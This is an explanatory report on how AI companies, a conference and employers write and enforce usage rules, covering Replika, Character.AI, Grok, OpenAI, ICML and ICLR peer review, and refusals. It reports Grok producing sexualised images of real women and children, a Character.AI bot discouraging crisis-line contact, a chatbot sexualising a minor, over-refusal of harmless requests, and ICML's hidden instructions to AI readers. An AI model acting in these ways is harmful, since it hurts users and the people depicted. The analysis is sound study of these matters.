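Replika, an app from the American company Luka, gives each user an AI companion. In early 2023, its paid subscription included erotic role-play. That February, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the app's lack of age checks. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), Luka responded by strengthening age checks and removing erotic role-play for everyone, including paying adults outside Italy.

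In late March Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, announced that only people who had joined before 1 February could have the old version back, to make up for the relationship they had lost. Child safety doesn't explain the cutoff, since a 15-year-old could have joined in January and a 40-year-old in March. Kuyda's reason fits better, because newcomers had lost nothing. But the exemption also helped Luka keep its existing subscribers, and users couldn't tell which reason mattered more.

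The age checks are a better test of whether Luka acted on the original concern. Luka quickly removed a feature for every adult, but in 2025, two years later, the Italian authority fined the company €5 million and found that its checks to keep children out were still deficient.

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* treats the removal as a natural experiment. Users felt that their companion had become someone else, mourned the old one and valued the new one less. The first update seems to have affected them most, although Luka may have adjusted its filters several times afterwards. These findings are about grief rather than compliance, and users might have grieved just as much if a technical fault had changed their companion's personality. Those who wanted the feature back could try to get past the chatbot's filters, wait, or switch to another app, but nobody seems to have counted how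 many did each.

Some users accused Luka, the company behind Replika, of hypocrisy. *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a study of Replika's app reviews, found complaints that the app used romantic or sexual content to push people towards paid features. "You used sex to sell your app and then denied it," one reviewer wrote. Other reviewers had wanted emotional support and were upset when their companion sent them sexual images. Luka faced anger both from people who wanted sexual content and from people who had never asked for it. The reviews don't show whether users who thought Luka hypocritical were more likely to get round its restrictions.

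### Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s

Character.AI lets people chat with millions of characters created by its users. It originally accepted teenagers aged 13 and over and said the service was safe for them. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls that in 2024 reporters found many characters devoted to suicide, and that one discouraged the reporters from contacting a crisis line. That year the mother of a 14-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company.

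In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and would first limit them to two hours a day. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, the company was acting on feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents, and would identify minors with its own age model and outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona. Character.AI said it wanted to set a "precedent that prioritizes teen safety" (Fortune, 2025).

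This looks like a rule revised for a stated reason. The company gave notice, phased in the change and expected to lose customers. Its chief executive at the time, Karandeep Anand, said that "some users will churn", according to Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures*. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports figures from a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general that suggest how many users might leave. By March 2025 Americans had created more than 21.6 million accounts, about a tenth of them with a declared age under 18. Lawsuits and regulators also gave the company a financial reason to act, but that doesn't make its concern for teenagers insincere.

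Enforcement is harder to judge. In October 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general told a court that Character.AI's restriction covered only users whom the company correctly identified as minors, that those users could get round it, and that it did not apply to a feature called Stories. The states also argued that the company had probably misclassified many minors as adults in earlier years. If so, a 15-year-old who had once given a false birth date could keep chatting unless the age model flagged the account, much as false birth dates may have helped some Australian teenagers keep their accounts. The states had reason to stress these gaps because they had failed to agree on safety terms with the company, and they did not say how many minors were still chatting.

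Nobody else seems to have measured it either. According to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), false ages are easy to give, and young people sharing their characters and conversations on TikTok are anecdotal evidence that they still get in. But some of those people may be over 18, and a video posted today can show a conversation from before the ban. Coinlive describes a wave of account deletions but links it to a widely shared message that the site showed people trying to leave, so the deletions are weak evidence on whether teenagers moved to other chatbots because of the ban.

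There is more evidence that teenagers were upset. "I cried over it for days," one wrote on Reddit, according to Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots*. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examined 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that software had classified as likely to come from teenagers. Some of the writers accepted limits on sexual content but objected to losing a source of comfort and creativity. They thought the restriction was too broad, which is different from thinking it was for show. One writer stopped using a platform after it asked for a face scan, because they feared being hacked or identified. Another told a chatbot that they were under age, and it continued to use sexual language. That writer had good reason to think the platform didn't enforce its protections. The study selected posts about attachment and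 overuse, so it can't show how common either experience was.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and the ban was probably not the main cause. The company partly blamed its legal costs, but its filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without them, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). On 2 December it named a successful bidder for the platform. Character.AI's chief executive, Colin Adams, said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the new owner was committed to upholding its safety standards. The attorneys general had warned that the ban was voluntary and that a buyer could reverse it at any time, so teenagers deciding whether to take it seriously now have to guess whether a company that did not make the ban intends to keep it.

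### Grok produces images that its maker's policy restricts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built Grok into the social network X. In 2025 xAI's acceptable use policy forbade "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" and sexualising children. In late December, X made it easy to edit other people's photographs with Grok, and users began asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis. It often did so in a public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, some 23,000 of which appeared to show children. That is around 190 images a minute.

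Not all of these images broke the written policy. The estimate included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, which xAI could argue were not pornographic. The policy did not clearly prohibit altering a woman's photograph to show her in a bikini, and xAI enforced it poorly where it did apply. Users could get either kind of image by typing a request, without a jailbreak. Someone who assumed that a chatbot would refuse anything its maker had banned could therefore have broken the policy without realising it.

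X at first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (quoted in Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). This was a weak deterrent because the threat covered only illegal images and, at 190 images a minute, most users could expect to escape punishment. Training Grok to refuse would have stopped many of these images without X having to find the users.

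On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. X said it could more easily hold paying users to account, which is plausible because they have given payment details. But subscribers could still make the images, so it also looked as if X was selling an exemption. Five days later X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers.

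It is unclear whether xAI had waived its rule for commercial gain or failed to enforce it. It had promoted a "spicy" mode for adult content since August 2025, so it saw a market for looser restrictions, but it could have offered that mode without letting people undress strangers in images. Its later restrictions did change the policy, though perhaps incompletely. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on Grok's platform, though failing to remove old images is a different failure from generating new ones.

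Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026, with the power to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. The European Commission opened its own later that month. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its Grok investigation in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that the October update also covered X's handling of hateful and terrorist posts, which still concerned Ofcom despite faster responses.

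This is the only one of the four episodes with an estimate of how much forbidden or nearly forbidden material people made, but the estimate covers a period when the safeguard hardly existed. A fall in the amount after 14 January would mainly show that Grok had begun to refuse. It would be weak evidence about whether users had come to respect the rule or had moved to one of the many apps built to undress people in photographs.

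### OpenAI promises adults more freedom

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made ChatGPT restrictive to protect people with mental health problems. He said it now had better ways to protect them and would allow erotica for verified adults from December, as it introduced fuller age checks. Two months earlier Altman had cited the lack of a sexualised avatar in ChatGPT as an example of OpenAI passing up growth, so critics could see the new policy as a commercial decision. OpenAI's stated principle was to treat adults like adults, and many adults had complained about the paternalism Altman was promising to end.

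OpenAI did not release an adult mode in December. In January 2026 it introduced age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as when the person is active and how old the account is. Adults mistaken for minors can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document. By September, after repeated delays, the adult mode had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to the Brazilian newspaper column *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026).

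Age prediction spares most people from having to prove their age, but even a fairly accurate system can inconvenience many adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and that the system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of adults. It would miss ten minors and put 90 minors and 45 adults in the restricted version, so a third of the people there would be adults. If those adults reacted like the participants in the AgeGuardian experiment, about half of whom refused a face scan, more than 20 of the 45 would stay restricted or leave, though fewer might refuse a company they know. A less strict system would free some of the adults but let more minors into any adult mode, which would be a good reason to delay launching one.

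In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which it applies automatically to every user it detects as under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. The launch followed criticism and legal complaints, according to *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (CNA, 2026). Seven weeks later Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, reported that some of the promised safeguards were not working. It found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). The group tested the safeguards, so its findings don't show how often teenagers tried to get round them or succeeded.

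OpenAI never released the adult mode, so it did not waive its restriction on erotica for commercial gain. If it had wanted only the revenue, it could have launched with a tick box for users to confirm their age. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told adults they should be free to have this material, yet more than a year later ChatGPT was still refusing to write it. For an adult who took Altman at his word, the rule is still enforced but has lost much of its point. That might lead people to try harder to get round it, or to use Grok instead, but no one has published a measurement of either. OpenAI could check its records for a rise in attempts to obtain erotica after the October 2025 announcement, using attempts to obtain other forbidden material as a comparison.

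### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Users can rarely check whether a company keeps its promises, but a regulator can demand its internal documents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which can include telling customers that a safeguard works when it doesn't. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions and how they enforced their own rules and age limits.

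In mid-October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a broader inquiry into possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how its models are designed. The subpoenas seek evidence and do not mean that either company broke the law.

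An inquiry like this could make safety rules more credible, because a company that knows it may have to produce its records has a stronger reason to enforce the rules it publishes. But it could also encourage companies to promise less. According to Bot Mutiny, American bankruptcy law provides a special privacy safeguard when a company has promised not to transfer its users' data, but Character.AI, which went bankrupt, had made no such promise in its policy. Dropping a safety promise would similarly make a company harder to accuse of deception without making its users any safer.

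## Rules on using AI at work and in peer review

ChatGPT will summarise a confidential report whether or not the user's employer allows it. Rules on using AI at work therefore depend on workers' willingness to obey and employers' ability to catch those who don't. The best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers judge each other's papers before publication. One large conference banned some of its reviewers, chosen at random, from using AI and looked for signs that they had broken the ban.

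### A ban that reviewers had accepted

In 2025, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned its reviewers from using AI. Some senior researchers thought such bans unrealistic, while others said reviewers who handed their work to AI were undermining authors' trust. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) set out a compromise with two rules. One banned AI at every stage. The other let reviewers use AI to understand a paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

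Reviewers said which rule they preferred, and authors could insist on the ban for their own papers. About 16% of reviewers preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive rule and 50% said either was fine, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). The organisers did not impose the ban on anyone who strongly preferred the permissive rule. But only about a quarter of the reviewers under the ban had preferred it, and most of the others had merely agreed to it. Some had little choice, because anyone whose own paper required AI-free reviews had to be willing to review without AI too. The organisers hoped reviewers would see this as fair and be more likely to comply.

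To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper that told any AI reading the file to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to use both by chance, and a person checked every match. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 506 reviewers under the ban, between 4 and 5% of the total, submitted 795 reviews containing both phrases, about 1.5% of all reviews written under the ban.

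The real number of violations must be higher. The check caught only people who gave the file to an AI and left the phrases in its output. It would have missed anyone who reworded the output or asked an AI to polish their own notes. In tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. The method was also public for almost the whole reviewing period. Agarwal and colleagues concede that it may have caught only some of the most careless users.

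### How many really broke it?

In an anonymous survey after the reviews were finished, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under the ban (22.5%) admitted using AI. That is about 15 times the share of reviews in which the hidden phrases revealed AI use. The other 77.5% said they had obeyed, somewhat more than the 55 to 70% who followed an arbitrary rule in the red-light experiments. But only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey, and Kim and colleagues excluded reviewers the conference had caught.

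They also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, commercial software that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

| Rule the reviewer preferred | Rule the reviewer got | Reviews classified as human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ban | 59% |
| Either | Ban | 47% |
| Either | Permissive | 37% |
| Permissive | Permissive | 29% |

The software therefore detected some AI writing in about half of the reviews written under the ban. Not all of these were violations, because the software makes mistakes and the ban excused inadvertent use of AI in tools such as grammar checkers. Still, the survey probably missed many people who broke the rule.

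The ban did change behaviour. ICML took 1,920 reviewers who had said either rule was fine and randomly assigned each to the ban or the permissive rule. In a sample of their reviews, the software classified 48% as human-written under the ban and 35% under the permissive rule, a gap of 13 points (plausible range about 7 to 19). Because the assignment was random, a difference in the reviewers' preferences cannot explain the gap.

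The permissive rule restricted reviewers less, but more of them admitted breaking it. Of the 425 survey respondents under that rule, 36.5% reported at least one use that it explicitly forbade. For example, 24% had used AI to brainstorm feedback or questions, and 16% to draft an outline or part of the review. More than 90% of reviewers under this rule were already using AI, so they could break it by asking one more question in the same chat. Many had also asked for the permissive rule, and may have been keener on AI to begin with.

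### Penalties and objections

ICML deleted the 795 reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. It also required one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, and rejected the paper if that person broke the ban. It rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 reviewers. The penalty was a real deterrent, but it also punished co-authors who may not have known about the violation.

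NeurIPS, another large AI conference, later used hidden instructions too. Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for it, objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects", according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Auer had at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. Nihar Shah, who led the check at ICML, reported "overwhelming support" for it from researchers tired of reviews pasted from a chatbot. Shah may be biased because he helped develop the method, but a check can annoy honest reviewers and still please authors.

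Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a summary of a report in *Nature*, quotes a critic who expected reviewers to avoid the ban by choosing the rule that lets them use AI. Such substitution would make compliance with the ban look better, because the reviewers most likely to break it would no longer be subject to it.

When ICML's organisers randomly moved some papers from the permissive rule to the ban, the acceptance rate was 27.0%, compared with 26.5% for the rest. Someone could also call the ban pointless because the difference was so small. But both rules forbade reviewers to let AI judge a paper, so the experiment did not compare human and AI judgement. The ban was also meant to respect authors who did not want anyone to feed their work to an AI, and acceptance rates don't measure whether it did.

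### ICLR's rule on disclosure

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let its 2026 reviewers use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Emi (2025) estimated in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* that AI had written 15,899 reviews in full and contributed to more than half of all reviews. Pangram sells the software behind these estimates. In Pangram's own test on ICLR reviews from 2022, the software never labeled a fully human review as fully AI-generated.

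ICLR's 21% and ICML's 1.5% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that a ban works far better than disclosure. The 21% comes from software that classifies text by how it is written, while the 1.5% counts only reviews that contained planted phrases. The rules also differed. ICML's ban covered even polishing one sentence with a chatbot, while ICLR allowed that but treated a wholly AI-written review as a possible breach of its ethics code. Pangram's estimates for the two conferences are closer, with some AI involvement in about half of the reviews under ICML's ban and more than half at ICLR, but they come from different versions of the software, applied months apart.

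ICLR enforced its rule less severely. In November 2025 it warned that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own papers rejected. ICLR (2026) later explained that it had run two detectors on every review and told the researchers supervising reviews which ones both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The supervisors took this into account when judging a review's quality. Reviewers they repeatedly flagged for poor work would not review again, but ICLR did not say how many there were. ICLR had good reason to be cautious, because detectors make mistakes and a reviewer can use AI to express a sound judgement, but a reviewer who saw no one punished might still conclude that the rule was for show.

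### Employees who use AI against policy

In late 2024 and early 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including about 32,000 workers. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) puts the share who concealed their use at 57%.

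KPMG (2025) found that only two in five employees knew of any policy or guidance on generative AI, and about 6% reported a ban, so the 44% does not mean that nearly half of workers defied a ban on AI. Some may have broken an older rule instead, such as one against sharing customer data. Hiding AI use is not necessarily a violation, because an employee may hide permitted use to get more credit for the work.

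Newer surveys mostly report higher figures, though they ask different questions and often come from companies that sell software or advice to employers. A 2026 survey for the software company PagerDuty covered 1,250 office workers at large companies in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States. Two in three said they had used AI at work knowing that company policy did not permit it, according to TechRadar's *Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability*. An August 2025 Cybernews survey of 1,003 American employees found that 59% used AI tools their employer had not approved, as MarketingProfs reports. That figure can include people whose employer has no rule on AI.

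### Why they do it

Only 21% of 1,020 employees in a May 2026 survey had clear AI guidelines for their role, according to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. ICML reviewers also said they had been unsure which uses were acceptable, but ICML had published examples of what the permissive rule allowed and forbade, and it displayed each reviewer's rule beside every paper. The two-thirds in PagerDuty's survey said they knew they were breaking policy. Better guidance would help people who are confused, but many rule-breakers apparently understand the rules already.

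Others say their employer doesn't give them good enough tools. In the Cybernews survey, 52% had approved AI tools but only 33% said these fully met their needs, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. But a Gartner survey of 12,004 people in early 2026 found that 88% of employees with AI tools from their employer also used personal ones for work, Dynamic Business reports. Some of their employers may have allowed this.

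Pressure to produce can make it harder to obey rules on AI use. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, quotes one who had to choose between using AI secretly and risking "lower productivity and being slower". Three participants used it on their own laptops instead of company devices. They may have had more to lose by obeying than most workers, because AI helped them with tasks that their sighted colleagues could do quickly. But ICML reviewers also blamed heavy workloads and lack of time. In the earlier decision rule, this pressure raises B, the benefit of breaking a restriction, and it can do so even for someone who thinks the restriction is right.

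Managers often tolerate violations. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of people using unapproved AI said their direct manager knew about it and supported it. These employees may reasonably think their manager's approval matters more than the written policy. In the interview study, a senior professional had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues' AI use when it seemed responsible and improved their work.

Some managers break the rules too. According to *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces*, 93% of executives and senior managers in the Cybernews survey used unapproved AI. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) reports that top executives were nearly twice as likely as frontline staff to favour speed over AI security controls. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of workers believed their company applied its AI policies differently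 to leaders. Even among senior leaders, the figure was 78%.

If these workers are right about the double standard, it is hypocrisy in the strict sense. But the published results do not show whether employees who see a double standard break the rule more often than those who don't. People who already use forbidden tools may also point to their boss as an excuse.

Employers enforce these rules at least some of the time. In PagerDuty's survey, 48% of workers had faced formal consequences, such as an official warning, and 53% had received informal advice to stop. These figures seem high for a practice that so many managers support, and they don't show how many people stopped after a warning.

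### What choice, clarity and checks might add

Under ICML's AI ban, 59% of reviews by people who had preferred the ban looked human, compared with 47% of reviews by those who had accepted either rule. Choosing a rule may make people feel bound by it, but people who dislike AI would probably choose the ban and use less AI under any rule. The organisers could separate these explanations by asking only some reviewers for their preference, imposing the ban on the rest, and comparing reviewers with similar attitudes to AI.

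The evidence on clarity is weaker, because no one compared a clear version of a rule with a vague one. Fewer people admitted breaking ICML's ban than its permissive rule. That may be because a total ban is easier to understand than a list of permitted uses, but a ban also removes the temptation to go a little further once the chatbot is open.

The effect of the checks is just as hard to isolate. All reviewers under the ban faced the same hidden instructions and the same threat of rejection, so the 13-point effect in the randomised comparison reflects both the rule and the fear of getting caught. Reviewers had not yet seen ICML carry out the threat. The 497 rejections may improve compliance next year, or reviewers may learn to remove the hidden text. ICML could test how much the check matters by reminding a random half of its reviewers about it.

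Such an experiment would be harder in a company, where colleagues would soon compare what they had been told. Comparing companies is no easier, because a firm that monitors AI use closely may also provide better tools and clearer instructions. Reviewers and employees also give different reasons for not using AI. At ICML, 62% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI cited the policy. In KPMG's survey, only 14% of the employees who never used AI at work said that it was not approved or allowed, while 58% said they had no use for it. This gap does not show that researchers are more obedient, because most of the ICML abstainers were under a ban and few of the employees were.

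## How AI usage policies could be written, explained and enforced

Unlike ICML and most employers, an AI company can build its rules into the product. Anthropic can train Claude to refuse a request, so that breaking the rule takes some effort. But usage policies also cover what people do with an answer after copying it out of the chat, and an AI company has even less chance of catching those violations than ICML did.

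### From written rule to banned account

A usage policy affects people at several stages. They accept the terms when they open an account, probably without reading them, just as hardly anyone opened AgeGuardian's privacy policy. When they make a request, the model may refuse because of its training, or a separate filter may block the request or the answer. Software also checks each account's activity for suspicious patterns, and staff review some of what it flags. The company can then warn the user, limit the account or close it, and the user can appeal.

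Claude's refusals don't match the written rules exactly. Anthropic tells users in its *Usage Policy* that being blocked does not by itself mean they have violated the policy. Most people will never read that sentence, and someone whose request Claude refuses will naturally assume the request broke the rules.

OpenAI and Google also combine automated detection with human review, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) and Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. The three companies differ more in the exceptions they allow and the figures they publish. The table draws on those pages, the rules in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), and the figures in Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

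| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Warning, slower or limited access, suspension, ban | Warning, limited access, ban | Notice, then restrictions for repeated violations |
| How to appeal | Form for banned users | Email or support request | Link in the restriction notice |
| Exceptions | Some government contracts; vetted security and life science users | Approved partners, case by case | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic uses; large public benefit |
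| Main figures on these pages, January to June 2026 | 11.4 million banned accounts | 126,597 child safety reports, no total for bans | None |

Anthropic's 11.4 million bans are nearly eight times the 1.45 million that the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gave for the previous six months. The total includes accounts from countries Anthropic doesn't serve and accounts that broke other terms, and the company doesn't break it down by rule, so the increase doesn't show that people misused Claude eight times as much.

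Enforcement is most visible for child safety and organised crime. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. OpenAI also publishes details of particular cases. In February it reported banning romance scammers, accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, and people behind a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026).

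Other written rules have no visible enforcement. OpenAI bans academic dishonesty, Anthropic bans submitting AI-assisted work without permission or attribution, and Google bans passing off AI content as purely human work in order to deceive. A cheating student and a teacher preparing a model answer might type the same request. A reviewer who pasted Claude's review into ICML's website would have broken Anthropic's rule as well as the conference's, but only the conference could have noticed. Anthropic also requires a qualified person to check personal legal or medical advice before a client relies on it, but it usually can't see whether this happens.

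The companies may punish some of these violations without publicising it. OpenAI does sort its moderation actions in the European Union by type of violation, in data files accompanying its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. But it counts warnings as suspensions in those files, so even there a reader can't easily tell how many people lost access.

### How people react to a refusal

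Researchers have mostly asked people how they feel about refusals. *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) compared four styles of denial in two studies, one on requests a model could not fulfil and the other on requests its policy forbade. Participants found a brief denial without a reason more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant, than the other styles. They generally liked being diverted to something else.

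In *Let Them Down Easy!*, 480 Americans each rated eight exchanges with a chatbot on seven-point scales, with a question and a motive to imagine for each. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people with. The chatbot either answered in full, refused flatly, refused with a reason, declined but offered related information, or gave a partial answer. The imagined motive made almost no difference to the ratings. Every kind of refusal lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction, but a partial answer lowered them less than half as much as a flat refusal.

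The partial answers were deliberately vague and did not admit to leaving anything out. Participants gave lower ratings to the closest thing to an honest version, a refusal that offered related information. The partial answers may therefore have been popular partly because people didn't notice that the chatbot had refused. Hiding a refusal conflicts with Tyler's point that people want authorities to be honest, and it prevents users who don't notice the refusal from objecting to it.

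Nahar and colleagues tested how often a chatbot can refuse before explanations stop helping. They showed 599 American participants a chatbot's responses to 18 questions, of which it refused none, two or four, depending on the group. With two refusals, an explanation raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. With four, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations were very short, such as that the chatbot had found conflicting information, and fuller ones might have raised satisfaction more.

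The same experiment shows why satisfaction is a poor target for a safety policy. Participants liked false answers more than refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than true ones. A chatbot that gave nine false answers and never refused scored 3.38 on average, while one that gave eight false answers and two explained refusals scored 3.21.

None of these three studies reported whether people tried to get round the refusal. Someone can find a refusal polite and still reword the request, because rewording takes only a few seconds. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that when a chatbot repeated a refusal word for word in emotionally or ethically sensitive conversations, users either escalated or stopped. Those who stopped may have accepted the refusal, or they may have opened a different chatbot.

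### Refusals of harmless requests

Nahar and colleagues cite high rates of over-refusal in tests, but these don't show how often a current chatbot refuses a harmless request in ordinary use. In one benchmark, Qwen2-VL, a Chinese model, refused 23.4% of harmless prompts outright. In another, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 wrongly refused 57% of the answerable questions in a factual task. Llama's refusals were linked to uncertainty about the answers, not to a safety rule. Both models are old by now, and designers of these tests often choose harmless prompts that look dangerous.

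More recent evidence indicates that over-refusal persists in specialist work. Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards* warns that Claude may block people who are testing a system's defences with its owner's permission, and invites them to apply for looser safeguards. Anthropic therefore knows that the safeguard blocks some legitimate work, but it doesn't say how much.

A chatbot can also enforce other people's performative restrictions. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models refuse to help someone evade a rule whether the rule is just, unjust or absurd. A model could give the same refusal to an employee who wants to skip a pointless form and one who wants to dodge a fire inspection.

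Most people in the British survey who remembered a refusal had tried to get round it. Each mistaken refusal therefore gives an ordinary person a reason to practise getting past safeguards and to doubt the next refusal. A company that wants less evasion should probably reduce these mistakes before it improves the wording of its refusals.

### Fewer rules, with reasons

A company could drop the rules it doesn't enforce and enforce the rest. The experiments on dishonesty suggest that breaking one rule makes it easier to break similar ones, although nobody seems to have tested this with usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) narrowed the company's rules on politics. The current policy targets deception and disruption, such as fake endorsements and false information about voting. OpenAI still bans political campaigning in general. A volunteer who asks ChatGPT to tidy up an honest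 leaflet for a council candidate may be breaking that rule, and would have trouble seeing what harm it prevented.

But enforcing every remaining rule could be worse than leaving some unenforced if it meant more surveillance. To enforce its ban on cheating, OpenAI would have to find out which users were students, what their teachers allowed and what they handed in. Deleting the ban would avoid this, but some students would take that as permission to cheat. OpenAI could instead tell students that it expects them to follow their school's rules, and leave the school to enforce them.

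Explaining refusals seems easier. People dislike unexplained refusals, and explanations may have reduced later violations on Reddit. But a precise reason also helps people who want to get past a safeguard. If a chatbot tells a user that a chemical's name triggered its filter, the user can leave the name out.

A chatbot can state the rule behind a refusal without revealing what in the request triggered it. A would-be bomber learns almost nothing from "I can't help make explosives, but I can explain how demolition companies get licences", while a curious student gets a related topic to pursue. For everyday rules, such as a ban on erotica, a company can explain more, because a few extra evasions do little damage. However, the results from Nahar and colleagues suggest that giving reasons can't make up for refusing too much.

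### Exceptions and appeals

Consistency matters because exceptions can make a rule look hypocritical. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for some government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. OpenAI may exempt approved partners, and lists the factors it considers, such as the proposed use and the partner's safeguards. These exceptions aren't hypocritical in themselves. Hospitals let nurses handle morphine, and few people conclude from this that drug laws are for show. But ordinary users can't tell whether a company made an exception for a good reason or to win a contract, a problem Replika's subscribers also faced.

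Users also want the same request to get the same answer. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues tested 16 models in *No for Some, Yes for Others* because earlier work had suggested that giving a model a persona, such as a person of a particular race or religion, could make it refuse harmless requests. A user who found that refusals depended on the persona would have good reason to think the safeguard arbitrary.

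However, the rules should not be identical in every product. A homework helper for ten-year-olds should refuse some requests that a tool for emergency doctors should answer. A company can keep the reasons for its limits consistent and publish who qualifies for an exception. It could also let adults choose stricter or looser settings for some everyday rules, as ICML let its reviewers state a preference, while keeping the most important safeguards the same for everyone.

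Appeals give people the hearing that Tyler found they wanted. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of appeals. In the previous six months, it received 52,000 appeals, and about 3% succeeded. The higher success rate could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes or that it became more willing to correct them. Neither percentage is the error rate for all bans, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 banned accounts. Some people with a good case may not have appealed, and people running thousands of fake accounts had little reason to.

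Providers can also suspend many accounts by mistake at once. OpenAI restored accounts after a mass suspension on 5 July 2026, according to a reply in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a thread on its developer forum. The user who had complained lost their account a day earlier, so the general fix did not cover it. A specialist team had reviewed that case by hand. The two kinds of ban probably looked much the same to the user.

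Appeals are expensive to handle, and a scammer can file one as easily as an innocent person. They can also be slow. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that replies are taking longer than usual. An appeal process would itself look performative if nobody replied in time, especially to someone who needs the account for work. The appeal form is for people who have lost an account. If Claude refuses a harmless request, the user can send feedback, but the quickest remedy is to reword the request.

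### Graded penalties and vetted users

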